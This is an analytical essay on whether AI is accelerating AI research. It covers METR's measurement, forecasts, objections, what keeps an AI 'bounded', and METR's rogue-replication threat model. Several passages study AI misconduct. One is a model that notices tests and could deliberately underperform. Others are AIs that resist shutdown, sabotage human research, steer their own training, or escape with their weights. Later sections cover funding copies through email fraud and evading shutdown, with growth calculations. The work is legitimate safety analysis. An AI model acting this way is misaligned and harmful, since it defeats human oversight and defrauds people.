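The measurement behind this uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score so that people can compare models from different years. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

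The result depends on how the analyst handles the data. Other reasonable methods gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap could exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Scores could be rising faster for reasons other than AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but thought other factors had probably contributed when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Researchers told METR of "signs of life", early results suggesting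 that this could change soon.

AI progress can speed up without AI doing the research, so the cause of an acceleration matters. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. This earlier acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. People had found that better technique themselves. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration seems to come on top of the earlier one.

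Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it thought these details could help other developers go faster. Bot Mutiny lists what is missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

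METR may also have been under pressure. One member of the team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this is a particular reason to think the estimate is too high or too low, but outsiders have to take more of it on trust than they would with an ordinary scientific paper.

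The measurement also covers a narrow range of work, because the benchmarks consist of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic's models are getting close to the top scores on many of them. Epoch AI similarly warned that the 2024 acceleration may have been smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to verify. A model can get much better at fixing bugs when an automatic test can check the fix, but only a little better at choosing which research project to pursue.

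Other measures are less clear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in March 2024 the company's best model could do software tasks that take a person about four minutes. That rose to about an hour and a half a year later, and to twelve hours a year after that. Task length therefore grew about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, which is very fast but not accelerating. The series stops in early 2026, so it misses most of the period in which METR saw the change.

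Revenue may be a better guide to AI's usefulness than test scores. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's growth sped up. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it.

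### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argued the day after it came out that a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she inferred from the doubling how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves.

AI has mainly sped up the search for better methods, not the growth of training compute, so better methods have to supply all of the extra progress. If the two used to contribute half each, doubling total progress requires the contribution from better methods to rise from half of the original total to one and a half times it, a threefold increase. If better methods used to contribute two-thirds, they need a 2.5-fold increase. Cotra estimates a 2.5- to 3-fold increase, which she widens to between 2- and 3-fold because METR's figures are uncertain.

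Cotra assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better methods. If computing power stays the same, the speed of progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

The last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which happens sooner when research goes faster. The boost from AI therefore has to keep growing to hold the new pace, and Cotra estimates that it is now about tenfold. She compares it to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes for everyone else. That would speed up research more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

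Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost from the company's internal models. The agreement is striking, but people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but it isn't clear that people have become better at estimating how much the tools help.

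Cotra then turns to the future. If the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive herself, and it depends on several assumptions:

- AI caused most of the doubling, and the benchmarks reflect real research ability.
- Labour can go on making up for a shortage of experiments.
- Each improvement in AI increases the boost to researchers by enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

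The second assumption affects even the estimate of today's boost. Under Cotra's square-root rule, making research 2.5 times faster takes about six times as much labour. With the less favourable figure from American manufacturing described earlier, it would take about eleven times as much. Researchers would then be getting more help from AI than Cotra thinks, but they would also be closer to the point where further help achieves little.

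METR's evidence mildly supports the extrapolation. Its researchers saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next twelve months, according to a summary by the website Globaia. But their view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project, and they may have missed some. Anthropic also redacted the details.

### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have set their own thresholds for this kind of progress, and in the autumn of 2026 two of them reported that they had reached one or were close. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety document published on 17 November with two new models, rates the stronger model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as "High" for AI self-improvement and the other, GPT-6.2 Sol, below that level. Astra is the first model with a High self-improvement rating that OpenAI has released to the public.

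Under OpenAI's 2025 rating rules, a model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The next level, Critical, is much closer to recursive self-improvement. A model reaches it by being a better research scientist than any human, or by making a model generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. OpenAI has not rated Astra Critical.

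The card separates the tests that decided the High rating from those included only as information. In earlier cards, OpenAI assessed self-improvement with tests of practical engineering. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 had to reproduce code changes by OpenAI's engineers, compete in machine learning contests, replicate published research, and diagnose problems that had each held up a major OpenAI project for at least a day. Such tests can show that a model can do parts of a researcher's job, but not how much faster the company now works, which METR tried to measure.

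The tests may also be getting less reliable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's review of the card, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of noticing when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, and the company would then underestimate the model's abilities.

As Cotra describes Anthropic's July 2026 policy, the company crosses its threshold when its models improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible reason for the speedup. Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing documents that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low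 risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### Forecasts after the assessment

METR's figures changed some forecasts within days. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027* described an intelligence explosion in 2027, forecasts when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. Before METR's assessment, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, gave a 50 per cent chance of it before 2029. Afterwards, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027.

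They calculated that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, which puts the company five months ahead of the scenario. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it leaves out choices such as Anthropic's decision later in November to delay its next training run. They published quickly and warned of possible errors in their modelling.

The same group had recently judged the scenario to be too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. Both comparisons can be right, because one concerns what AI models can do and the other concerns how much AI speeds up research. Still, the forecast moved this far on one company's data, most of it secret, and it could move back if the next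 measurement differs.

Others were less surprised. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz changed his expectations only slightly, because the companies had been reporting something similar. Six weeks earlier, in the document accompanying its Claude Opus 5.5 model, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A later document gave about 1.7. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Anyone looking only at released models could reasonably have concluded that there had been one jump and no lasting change of pace. By contrast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

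Paul Christiano's forecast drew attention because he had long been the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff. In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is fairly good at it. Companies would use that one because it is profitable, so progress would speed up early, and the extremely good AI would arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He answered the comparison with chimpanzees by arguing that evolution did not select for the ability to do science, so the ability could appear suddenly as a by-product, but AI companies work directly on the abilities they want and should improve them step by step.

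In a November 2026 interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), Paul Christiano gave a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, within a year there could be superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano, who had recently joined OpenAI's board but spoke as a private citizen, called on AI companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft.

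The new forecast is only partly consistent with the old argument. AI that is fairly good at AI research did arrive first, and progress sped up gradually enough for METR to measure it. But by Christiano's economic definition, a takeoff is slow only if a four-year doubling of world output comes first. If superintelligence came within a year and quickly transformed the economy, there would be no time for that doubling. The takeoff would be sudden for almost everyone outside the laboratories, even though it was gradual inside them.

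Informed people still disagree widely about how soon an intelligence explosion could happen. In Patel's interview *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at more than 50 per cent. The researcher Ege Erdil put it at around 20 per cent, and his middle estimate for the full automation of work was 2040. Both thought that even a chance of around 20 per cent warranted serious planning.

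### Naam's objection

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but thinks the feedback is far too weak for an explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself.

On the simplest reading, each unit of improvement in AI leads to only 0.1 to 0.2 units of further improvement, so the effect would fade out, like a reactor with k well below 1. AI would keep improving only as long as companies kept adding chips, money and people. Naam argues that they are doing this, and that it takes exponentially more resources to keep progress at its current pace. Better AI might be needed just to stop progress from slowing down.

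He also argued that real research is harder than the benchmarks suggest, and that gains that look impressive on paper bring sharply diminishing returns in practice. He still expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated its progress.

Naam published in September, six weeks before METR. He argued, among other things, that there were no signs of acceleration, and METR's figures weaken that argument considerably. They weaken his main argument much less, because a weak feedback loop can still speed up research without the speedup sustaining itself. Cotra expects the boost from AI to keep outpacing the growing difficulty of research, while Naam expects it to fall behind.

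The economist Noah Smith, who published the piece on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that the answer matters much in practice. He wrote in the introduction that AI is improving so quickly that it will look godlike by 2040 either way. He may be right about 2040, but the answer matters more for 2027, when it would determine how long governments have to prepare.

### Thorstad's objection

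The philosopher David Thorstad made a more general case in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. The claim requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and Thorstad argued that such growth is rare enough to require strong evidence. The philosopher David Chalmers had supported the claim by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. Thorstad replied that this assumption is what needs defending.

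He doubted it partly because of the bottlenecks, physical limits and increasingly scarce ideas discussed earlier. By one well-known estimate, doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argued that even exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting.

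That last argument depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten. So if a program's rating climbs steadily, its expected score relative to any fixed opponent's grows exponentially. It isn't obvious whether that counts as slow growth in intelligence, because there is no agreed unit of intelligence. The benchmark index behind METR's figures has a similar problem. Its scores can show that progress sped up, but not how much more intelligent a model has become.

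The example of computer chips is also weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. Chip density kept doubling for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers, and AI might supply researchers much faster than companies can hire them. Thorstad's demand for evidence is more convincing. When he wrote, supporters had to rely mostly on analogies and models. METR has since measured a first effect of AI on AI progress, but one doubling of the pace is far short of the sustained acceleration that his opponents' argument requires.

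### What AI researchers think

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects itself. They disagreed about what would follow and when. Researchers at the leading companies took explosive growth more seriously than the academics did.

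That split has at least two explanations. Company researchers see unreleased models and internal data, so they may know more. They also chose to work at companies trying to automate research, and may gain from the belief that it will succeed. METR's assessment slightly favours the first explanation, since its staff shifted towards expecting faster progress after seeing private data and had no stake in the company.

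The interviews are better for finding out what arguments researchers make than for counting how many hold each view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. The interviewers also looked for people who had worked on self-improving AI or thought deeply about it, and such people are more likely than their colleagues to find the idea plausible. The interviews also took place before the period in which METR found progress speeding up. Experts were similarly divided at a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025. According to CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, some saw the use of AI in research as the start of full automation, and others saw it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

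Seventeen of the 25 expected companies to keep their best research AIs increasingly to themselves, often to protect a lead over competitors. Hanson's forecast in the 2008 debate relied on new methods spreading from firm to firm. If the most useful method is a model that never leaves the company, new methods will spread more slowly, and one firm could pull further ahead than his account of economic history suggests.

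### Speed-up, compounding and foom

The question of whether an intelligence explosion is under way has three parts: whether AI speeds up AI research, whether that speed-up compounds, and whether it compounds fast enough to count as foom.

The evidence for the first claim is good, since METR's estimate, the companies' own figures and their staff's reports all support it. The size of the effect is much less certain, and the best measurement comes from one company and one kind of task.

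The second claim is plausible but unproven. Suppose progress now runs at twice its old pace, and consider progress that would have taken five years at the old pace. If the pace stays at double, it takes two and a half years. If the pace doubles again after each calendar year, it takes one year and nine months. If the pace doubles each time AI completes a year's worth of that progress, the first year's worth takes six months, the second three, the third a month and a half, and all five just under a year. Only the last two cases compound, but all three are identical for the first six months, so a single measurement of the current pace can't distinguish between them.

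Repeated measurements could show whether progress is compounding. The published estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 are mostly successive attempts to measure the same change with newer models added, so the increase between them doesn't establish that the pace is still rising. If METR or someone else measured the pace in the same way in mid-2027 and found that it had risen to three or four times the old rate without faster growth in computing power, that would be strong evidence of compounding. A pace still near twice the old rate would favour Naam's view.

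No direct evidence yet supports the third claim. In the fastest of the three cases, the fifth year's worth of progress takes eleven days, and all the later years' worth fit into the next eleven. Pretraining a leading model now takes months, so a foom would require AI to shorten that step drastically or make large gains without repeating it. Nobody outside the companies has reported AI doing either.

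Even if AI research speeds up explosively, other fields might not. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026), Cotra suggests measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. The measure is how many years of progress at the old pace these fields would make in one calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. Many people who expect human-level AI soon expect that number to stay low. METR's assessment has little bearing on it because METR measured only work done on computers.

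## What makes an AI bounded

An AI company can double its pace of progress without making its finished models any more capable, because most models' weights stop changing when training ends and the next advance comes in a new model. How fast a company is progressing therefore doesn't determine whether a particular AI is bounded.

### The two conditions

An AI is bounded if it does not raise its own intelligence and starts with modest resources. Both conditions need more precise definitions before anyone can apply them.

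*Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) uses a common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On that definition alone, an AI with a million dollars is more intelligent than an identical AI with nothing, because money helps with most goals. A fair comparison has to hold resources fixed. Suppose engineers give today's version of an AI and a copy saved a month ago the same hardware, outside tools, facts and time, and test both on a wide range of unfamiliar problems. If today's version does clearly better because of something the AI did, the AI has raised its own intelligence. The engineers can ignore a slight gain as long as last month's test results still predict what the AI can do.

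An AI's resources are modest if the people who supply them could cut them off by ordinary means, such as closing an account or seizing a server, and if the resources are far too small to train a model as good as the AI itself. A few dozen chips and the income of a small firm would qualify. This condition applies only to the resources the AI starts with, because if an AI stopped being bounded as soon as it grew rich, the claim that no bounded AI could take over the world would be true merely by definition.

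An AI can be neither bounded nor runaway. For example, an AI that makes itself 30 per cent better at most things and then gets stuck has improved itself without setting off an intelligence explosion.

### Known-algorithm agents

A system can meet the condition on intelligence but fail the one on resources. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, a page from the reference site where Yudkowsky set out many of his ideas, describes a powerful AI that people built from algorithms they understand and that does not extensively modify itself. Its power could come from running on an enormous number of computers. In the page's example, an AI on Google's or Amazon's machines solves protein folding and works out how to build nanotechnology, while its builders continuously monitor it and the problems it works on.

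A known-algorithm agent might be the most powerful system in the world, unlike a spam filter, which is safe because it can't do much. Any safety the agent offers comes from its builders' knowledge of how it works, which stays up to date because the AI doesn't rewrite itself. The builders would not have to prove, for instance, that its goals would survive a redesign. Today's language models fit the description only in part. Their developers know the algorithm that trains them, but can't fully interpret the billions of weights that store what a model has learned.

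A developer who builds only known-algorithm agents gives up whatever self-improvement would have added, and may lose a race to somebody less careful. Arbital also warns that intending to build such an agent isn't enough. People can't rewrite their brains, but they invented calculators because they wanted to do arithmetic differently than brains do. Similarly, an AI that "wants" to think differently might build a tool to do so out of whatever it can reach.

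One commenter on the page doubted that the distinction matters much, arguing that if an AI designs a successor against its builders' wishes, the builders have already lost control and the successor hardly makes things worse. The commenter allowed an exception for a very fast takeoff, in which a local failure could become a catastrophe before anyone corrected it. So the value of ruling out self-improvement depends partly on how fast one expects it to happen.

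### Levels of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" covers changes that have little in common. Turchin sorts them into four main levels:

- **Hardware:** the AI gets faster processors, more of them, or chips designed for its kind of work.
- **Learning:** it reads, practises, runs experiments, or learns how to learn.
- **Code:** it fixes bugs, writes new subprograms, rewrites its core or designs a new AI from scratch.
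- **Goals:** it changes its subgoals or comes to interpret its main goal differently.

An AI can also become more effective by acquiring money, allies or copies of itself. By the test above, extra hardware and money don't raise its intelligence. A change of goals may alter everything it does without making it smarter. The difficult cases involve learning and code.

Turchin argues that an AI could become mildly superintelligent without any recursive loop. The full scheme has about thirty kinds of improvement. If each doubled the AI's effectiveness once, and the gains multiplied, the total would be 2^30, or about a billion. But if each added only 10 per cent, the total would be about 17-fold, and lower still if many of the gains overlapped. Nobody has measured these gains for a general AI. Still, the definition has to exclude large one-off gains as well as recursive ones, because an AI that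 never used one improvement to find the next could still become far more capable than its old test results indicate.

### Three reasons an AI might not improve itself

An AI may be unable to improve itself because it lacks the skill. In mid-2026, Anthropic reported that its models could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but were still much worse at choosing which goals to pursue. That gap is closing. The company collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked its models what they would have done instead. Its best model of November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51 per cent of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64 per cent of the time. Because the researchers' choices at those moments were unusually poor, the scores are better evidence that the models are improving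 than that they have better judgement than researchers.

Turchin points out that self-improvement could begin in an AI that is excellent at writing code but poor at understanding people. Weakness in conversation or planning is therefore little reassurance that an AI can't improve itself.

A skilled AI may still lack the resources it needs. In Conitzer's experiment, the AI had the skill to train a language model but only enough computing power for a small one. Testing takes a lot of resources too. To confirm that a new version of a chess program is 1 per cent better, a programmer has to run more than 10,000 games against the old version, and a general AI has far more to test than a chess program.

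People may also prevent an AI from improving itself. They can encrypt its code, keep the program physically separate from its working memory, or install hidden circuit breakers that stop it at signs of dangerous activity. Turchin lists these measures and notes that they protect only against AIs whose owners use them. Even an AI shut inside one computer can still think up better rules for its own thinking, though it can't get new hardware and would struggle to copy itself.

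The remaining possibility is that an AI has the skill and the means and nobody stops it, but it chooses not to.

### Why an AI might choose not to

The classic case for an intelligence explosion assumes that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Peter Salib, a law professor, challenged that assumption in 2024 in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. The paper takes the usual argument for why people should fear advanced AI and applies it to an AI that is thinking of building a better one. (Words like "want" and "fear" are shorthand. The argument needs only an AI that acts as if it had such attitudes.)

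The usual argument has three premises:

1. Any level of ability can go with any goal, so a very capable AI need not share its maker's aims.
2. Some subgoals, such as staying switched on and gathering resources, help with nearly every final goal, and a capable AI that pursues them is dangerous to whoever is in the way.
3. It is hard to make a capable AI pursue exactly what its maker intends.

None of the premises requires the maker to be human. Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a more capable AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts to dismantle the computers its maker runs on. When the maker tries to switch it off, the steel collector destroys the maker, because it couldn't collect steel if it were switched off.

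Salib thinks that giving the successor the same goal could easily fail to solve the problem. If each AI's training rewards it only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two will compete for the same metal even though their goals are identical. They could share a single reward, but an AI doesn't necessarily learn to value what its training rewarded. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI to open chests with keys in a setting where there were always more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for, because it had learned to value the keys themselves.

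The paper-clip maker might similarly have learned to value bending metal. If it built a more inventive successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting is more efficient and learn to value that. The successor would make more paper clips, but by the first AI's values it would be wasting metal that could have been bent.

The AI faces the same difficulty if it modifies itself instead of building a separate successor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on agents that are part of the world they act in, finds no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. The mathematical analysis in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives this some support. An agent that optimises imperfectly can drift exponentially from its original goals as it modifies itself, but an agent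 whose only limitation is incomplete knowledge does not.

Whether a real AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the danger, and to align a successor with its own goals. Salib expects recognising the danger to come first, because most people can follow the argument, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. An AI that gained the abilities in that order would understand the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau for a time at around human level, "at least if AIs have their way".

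### Replies to Salib

An AI might solve the alignment problem or get around it. It could test each successor and switch off any that went wrong while it was still the stronger one. Its task may also be easier than ours, because it only has to preserve goals already in its weights, while people have to work out what they want and then get it into a machine. Salib answers that an AI's learned goals are scattered across billions of numbers, so the AI would first have to learn to interpret them, which is also one of the main obstacles for human researchers.

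That answer applies better to a complete redesign than to small changes. Turchin expects an AI to prefer gradual improvements, such as learning, extra hardware and new subprograms, because they are predictable and don't change its core. Salib's argument gives it little reason to avoid most of these. A cautious AI might therefore become noticeably more capable without ever building a successor.

An AI might also not care whether its goals survive. In a discussion on LessWrong, KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, argued much as Salib had, and added that almost any AI with goals would want to preserve them. One reader replied that if 99 AIs out of 100 refuse to build a successor, the hundredth will build it. The same reader pointed out that a current AI agent asked to speed up a piece of code will do so, and is very unlikely to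 investigate whether the code will one day train a rival. Others asked why anyone should expect such systems to have stable goals. An AI's goal could even favour its own replacement. A commenter on another post, *if alignment is hard then so is self improvement*, imagined an AI that wants as much intelligence in the universe as possible and would build its successor knowing that the successor would destroy it.

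Salib has a partial answer to the case of the hundredth AI. The first AIs able to improve themselves would be few, and they might coordinate better than people do, for example by showing one another their code. They might also sabotage human research by corrupting data or planting bugs. But this answer again assumes that the AIs have goals to protect, and Salib concedes that people could use AIs unaware of their own goals to build better ones.

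The most damaging reply is that developers will improve AI whatever the AI would prefer, and they are already using AI to do it. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, including code for developing later versions of Claude. Anthropic had also seen no sign by mid-2026 of the predicted plateau in any ability it could measure. This doesn't refute the argument, because people still decide what these models work on, but reluctance matters mostly for an AI that has escaped and makes its own decisions. It is a real consideration in that case, though too uncertain to rely on.

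### Borderline cases

An AI that writes itself better tools usually remains bounded. A script that searches a database saves time, but the same model does the thinking, and a copy of the AI from last month would do just as well with the same script. This changes if the tool takes over the thinking, as when the AI builds a separate reasoning program and hands it every hard problem. The program then counts as part of the AI in the test, and if it reasons better than the original across most subjects, the AI has raised its own intelligence.

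An AI that keeps notes can normally be bounded too. Notes on customers, passwords and past jobs are facts, which both versions receive in the test. They can still make an AI more dangerous, since a single password might let it escape the computer it is confined to. Notes on how to think are harder to classify. Eurisko, an early program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, improved its performance partly by finding rules about rules. If an AI's notes on method made it much better at unfamiliar problems in most fields, it would no longer be bounded, even though its weights had not changed.

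Whether an AI that fine-tunes a copy of itself is still bounded depends on what the copy gains. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that adjusts a finished model's weights, and it needs far less hardware than training from scratch. The AI is still bounded if the copy only learns the format of a particular firm's invoices, but not if the copy becomes better at reasoning in general and replaces the original.

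An AI could also influence its own training without directly changing its weights. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes an example from the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Sable, a fictional AI, knows that its company will train it further on its answers to some math problems. While solving them, it repeats certain thoughts so that the training will make its future versions think those thoughts more often. If this changes only Sable's goals, Sable hasn't become more intelligent, but its developers have lost some control over it. If it makes later versions reason better, Sable is using the company's chips to improve itself.

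An AI can rent more chips and still be bounded. It can run faster or run more copies of itself, but each copy is only as intelligent as before. With enough chips, though, it could train a replacement. At 10^15 operations a second per chip, repeating one of the largest training runs of 2025 would take at best about 32 years on 100 chips, three years on 1,000 chips, or four months on 10,000 chips, assuming every chip works at full speed. Somewhere between 100 and 10,000 chips, a lack of hardware stops being the obstacle, but the AI remains bounded until it actually trains something better than itself.

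An AI that its company upgrades every few months is bounded only between upgrades. If people do the upgrading, the AI isn't raising its own intelligence, but plans based on its old test results will still be wrong. If the AI does much of the research, it makes more sense to treat the company and its AI as one improving system, as Turchin does with "self-improving organizations". A stolen copy gets no upgrades, so it can be bounded while the company's version is not. But the copy could pay for access to a newer model and give it the hardest problems. This wouldn't raise the copy's own intelligence, but it would let the copy perform better than its old tests predicted, unless the newer model's provider cut it off.

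### Which boundaries an AI carries with it

An AI's skill and goals are properties of the AI, so a copy that thieves take to another country is as good at research, and as reluctant to build a successor, as the original. Its chips, its money, the restrictions on access to its code and the people watching it are part of its surroundings, and it can lose or gain several of them in a day. A model that customers reach through a company's website normally can't read its own weights. A copy that has escaped with the weights file can, and it is no longer subject to the company's circuit breakers. But it has also lost access to the company's data centres, so it may be unable to improve itself even if no one is stopping it.

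Even the properties an AI carries with it can stop holding it back when its surroundings change. An AI that couldn't have invented a better training method may be able to follow one that somebody else publishes. Its reluctance can also give way. Turchin describes an AI that is trying to seize power and is neutral about risk. It will forgo extensive self-improvement if

p₁ > p₂ × p₃

where p₁ is its chance of success as it is, p₂ is its chance of success after improving itself, and p₃ is the chance that it survives the process. Suppose these are 30, 80 and 25 per cent. Improving itself offers a 20 per cent chance overall, so the AI stays as it is. If people then start to shut down its servers and its chance of success as it is falls to 10 per cent, self-improvement becomes the better gamble, although neither its skill nor its goals have changed.

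## How an AI could grow without becoming smarter

An AI that never improves itself can still become more powerful by running more copies. The freelancing AI on the rented servers can spend what it has left after rent on another server and run a second copy there, which also earns money. The copies are no smarter than the original, but people now have to find more servers to shut the AI down, and it has more money to replace the ones it loses.

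Researchers were measuring the abilities an AI would need to grow this way before any AI had much of them. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, from the evaluations team that later became METR, called the combination "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning getting resources, making copies of oneself and coping with unfamiliar obstacles. The four simple agents they built managed only the easiest of twelve test tasks. The paper also warned that once a system can do all this, it may become much harder to put limits on what it can do.

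### METR's chain of conditions

METR calls this scenario rogue replication. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in November 2024, analyzes it as a series of conditions. The AI has to escape human control, earn enough money to cover its costs, spread, and survive attempts to shut it down.

An AI could escape its developer's control if thieves stole its weights, if the AI copied its own weights out of the company, or if the developer published them. Publication makes this step trivial because anyone can download the model, run it on a server and tell it to support itself.

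The AI could cover its costs through honest work, but METR looked closely at crime. Its main example was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose as a manager or supplier and ask an employee to make a payment. METR estimated that AIs with 5 per cent of that market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

If a chip rents for $2 an hour, $200 million a year would pay for about 11,000 chips running nonstop. METR found no decisive barrier to an AI population that does the work of thousands or even millions of people. The range is so wide partly because nobody knew how many chips an AI would need to match one worker. Karnofsky's argument about a rival population of AIs requires roughly the top of that range.

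METR thought authorities would struggle to eliminate AIs that were competent at staying hidden and had spread across many small groups of machines.

An AI has to meet all four conditions, so the scenario is less likely than any one of them. If each had an even chance and they were independent, an AI would meet all four about 6 per cent of the time. They aren't independent, though. An AI that is good enough at fraud to pay for thousands of chips is probably also fairly good at hiding. And if many people set AIs loose, only one of those AIs has to meet all four conditions for the scenario to happen.

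METR nevertheless gave the scenario lower priority than other threats, because it wasn't sure that rogue AIs would add much to the risk from AI. Criminals have little reason to release an AI that nobody controls, since they can run the same AI themselves and keep the money. Large-scale harm would also probably require specific dangerous abilities, which evaluators can test for directly. A million AIs that can do nothing worse than email fraud would cause large financial losses, but they wouldn't threaten civilisation.

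### Income, copies and doubling time

Suppose running one copy of an AI costs $100 a day, each copy earns $150 a day, and starting a new copy costs $3,000 in deposits and setup. Each copy would then make a profit of $50 a day and could pay for another copy after 60 days.

If the copies pool their profits, the population grows faster than that, because new copies start earning before the older ones have each saved $3,000. The doubling time is then

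doubling time ≈ 0.69 × start-up cost ÷ (daily income − daily running cost)

which comes to about 42 days. Ten copies would become 10,000 in less than fourteen months.

The result depends heavily on the gap between income and cost. If each copy earned $110 instead of $150, a 27 per cent drop, the doubling time would rise fivefold, to about seven months. If each earned less than $100, the copies couldn't pay their rent and the population would shrink.

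Each copy will probably earn less as the number of copies grows, because they compete for the same customers or victims. Suppose each additional copy lowers every copy's daily income by one cent.

| Copies | Daily income per copy | Daily profit per copy | Doubling time at that rate | Total daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150 | $50 | 42 days | $500 |
| 1,000 | $140 | $40 | 52 days | $40,000 |
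| 2,500 | $125 | $25 | 83 days | $62,500 |
| 4,000 | $110 | $10 | 208 days | $40,000 |
| 5,000 | $100 | $0 | no growth | $0 |

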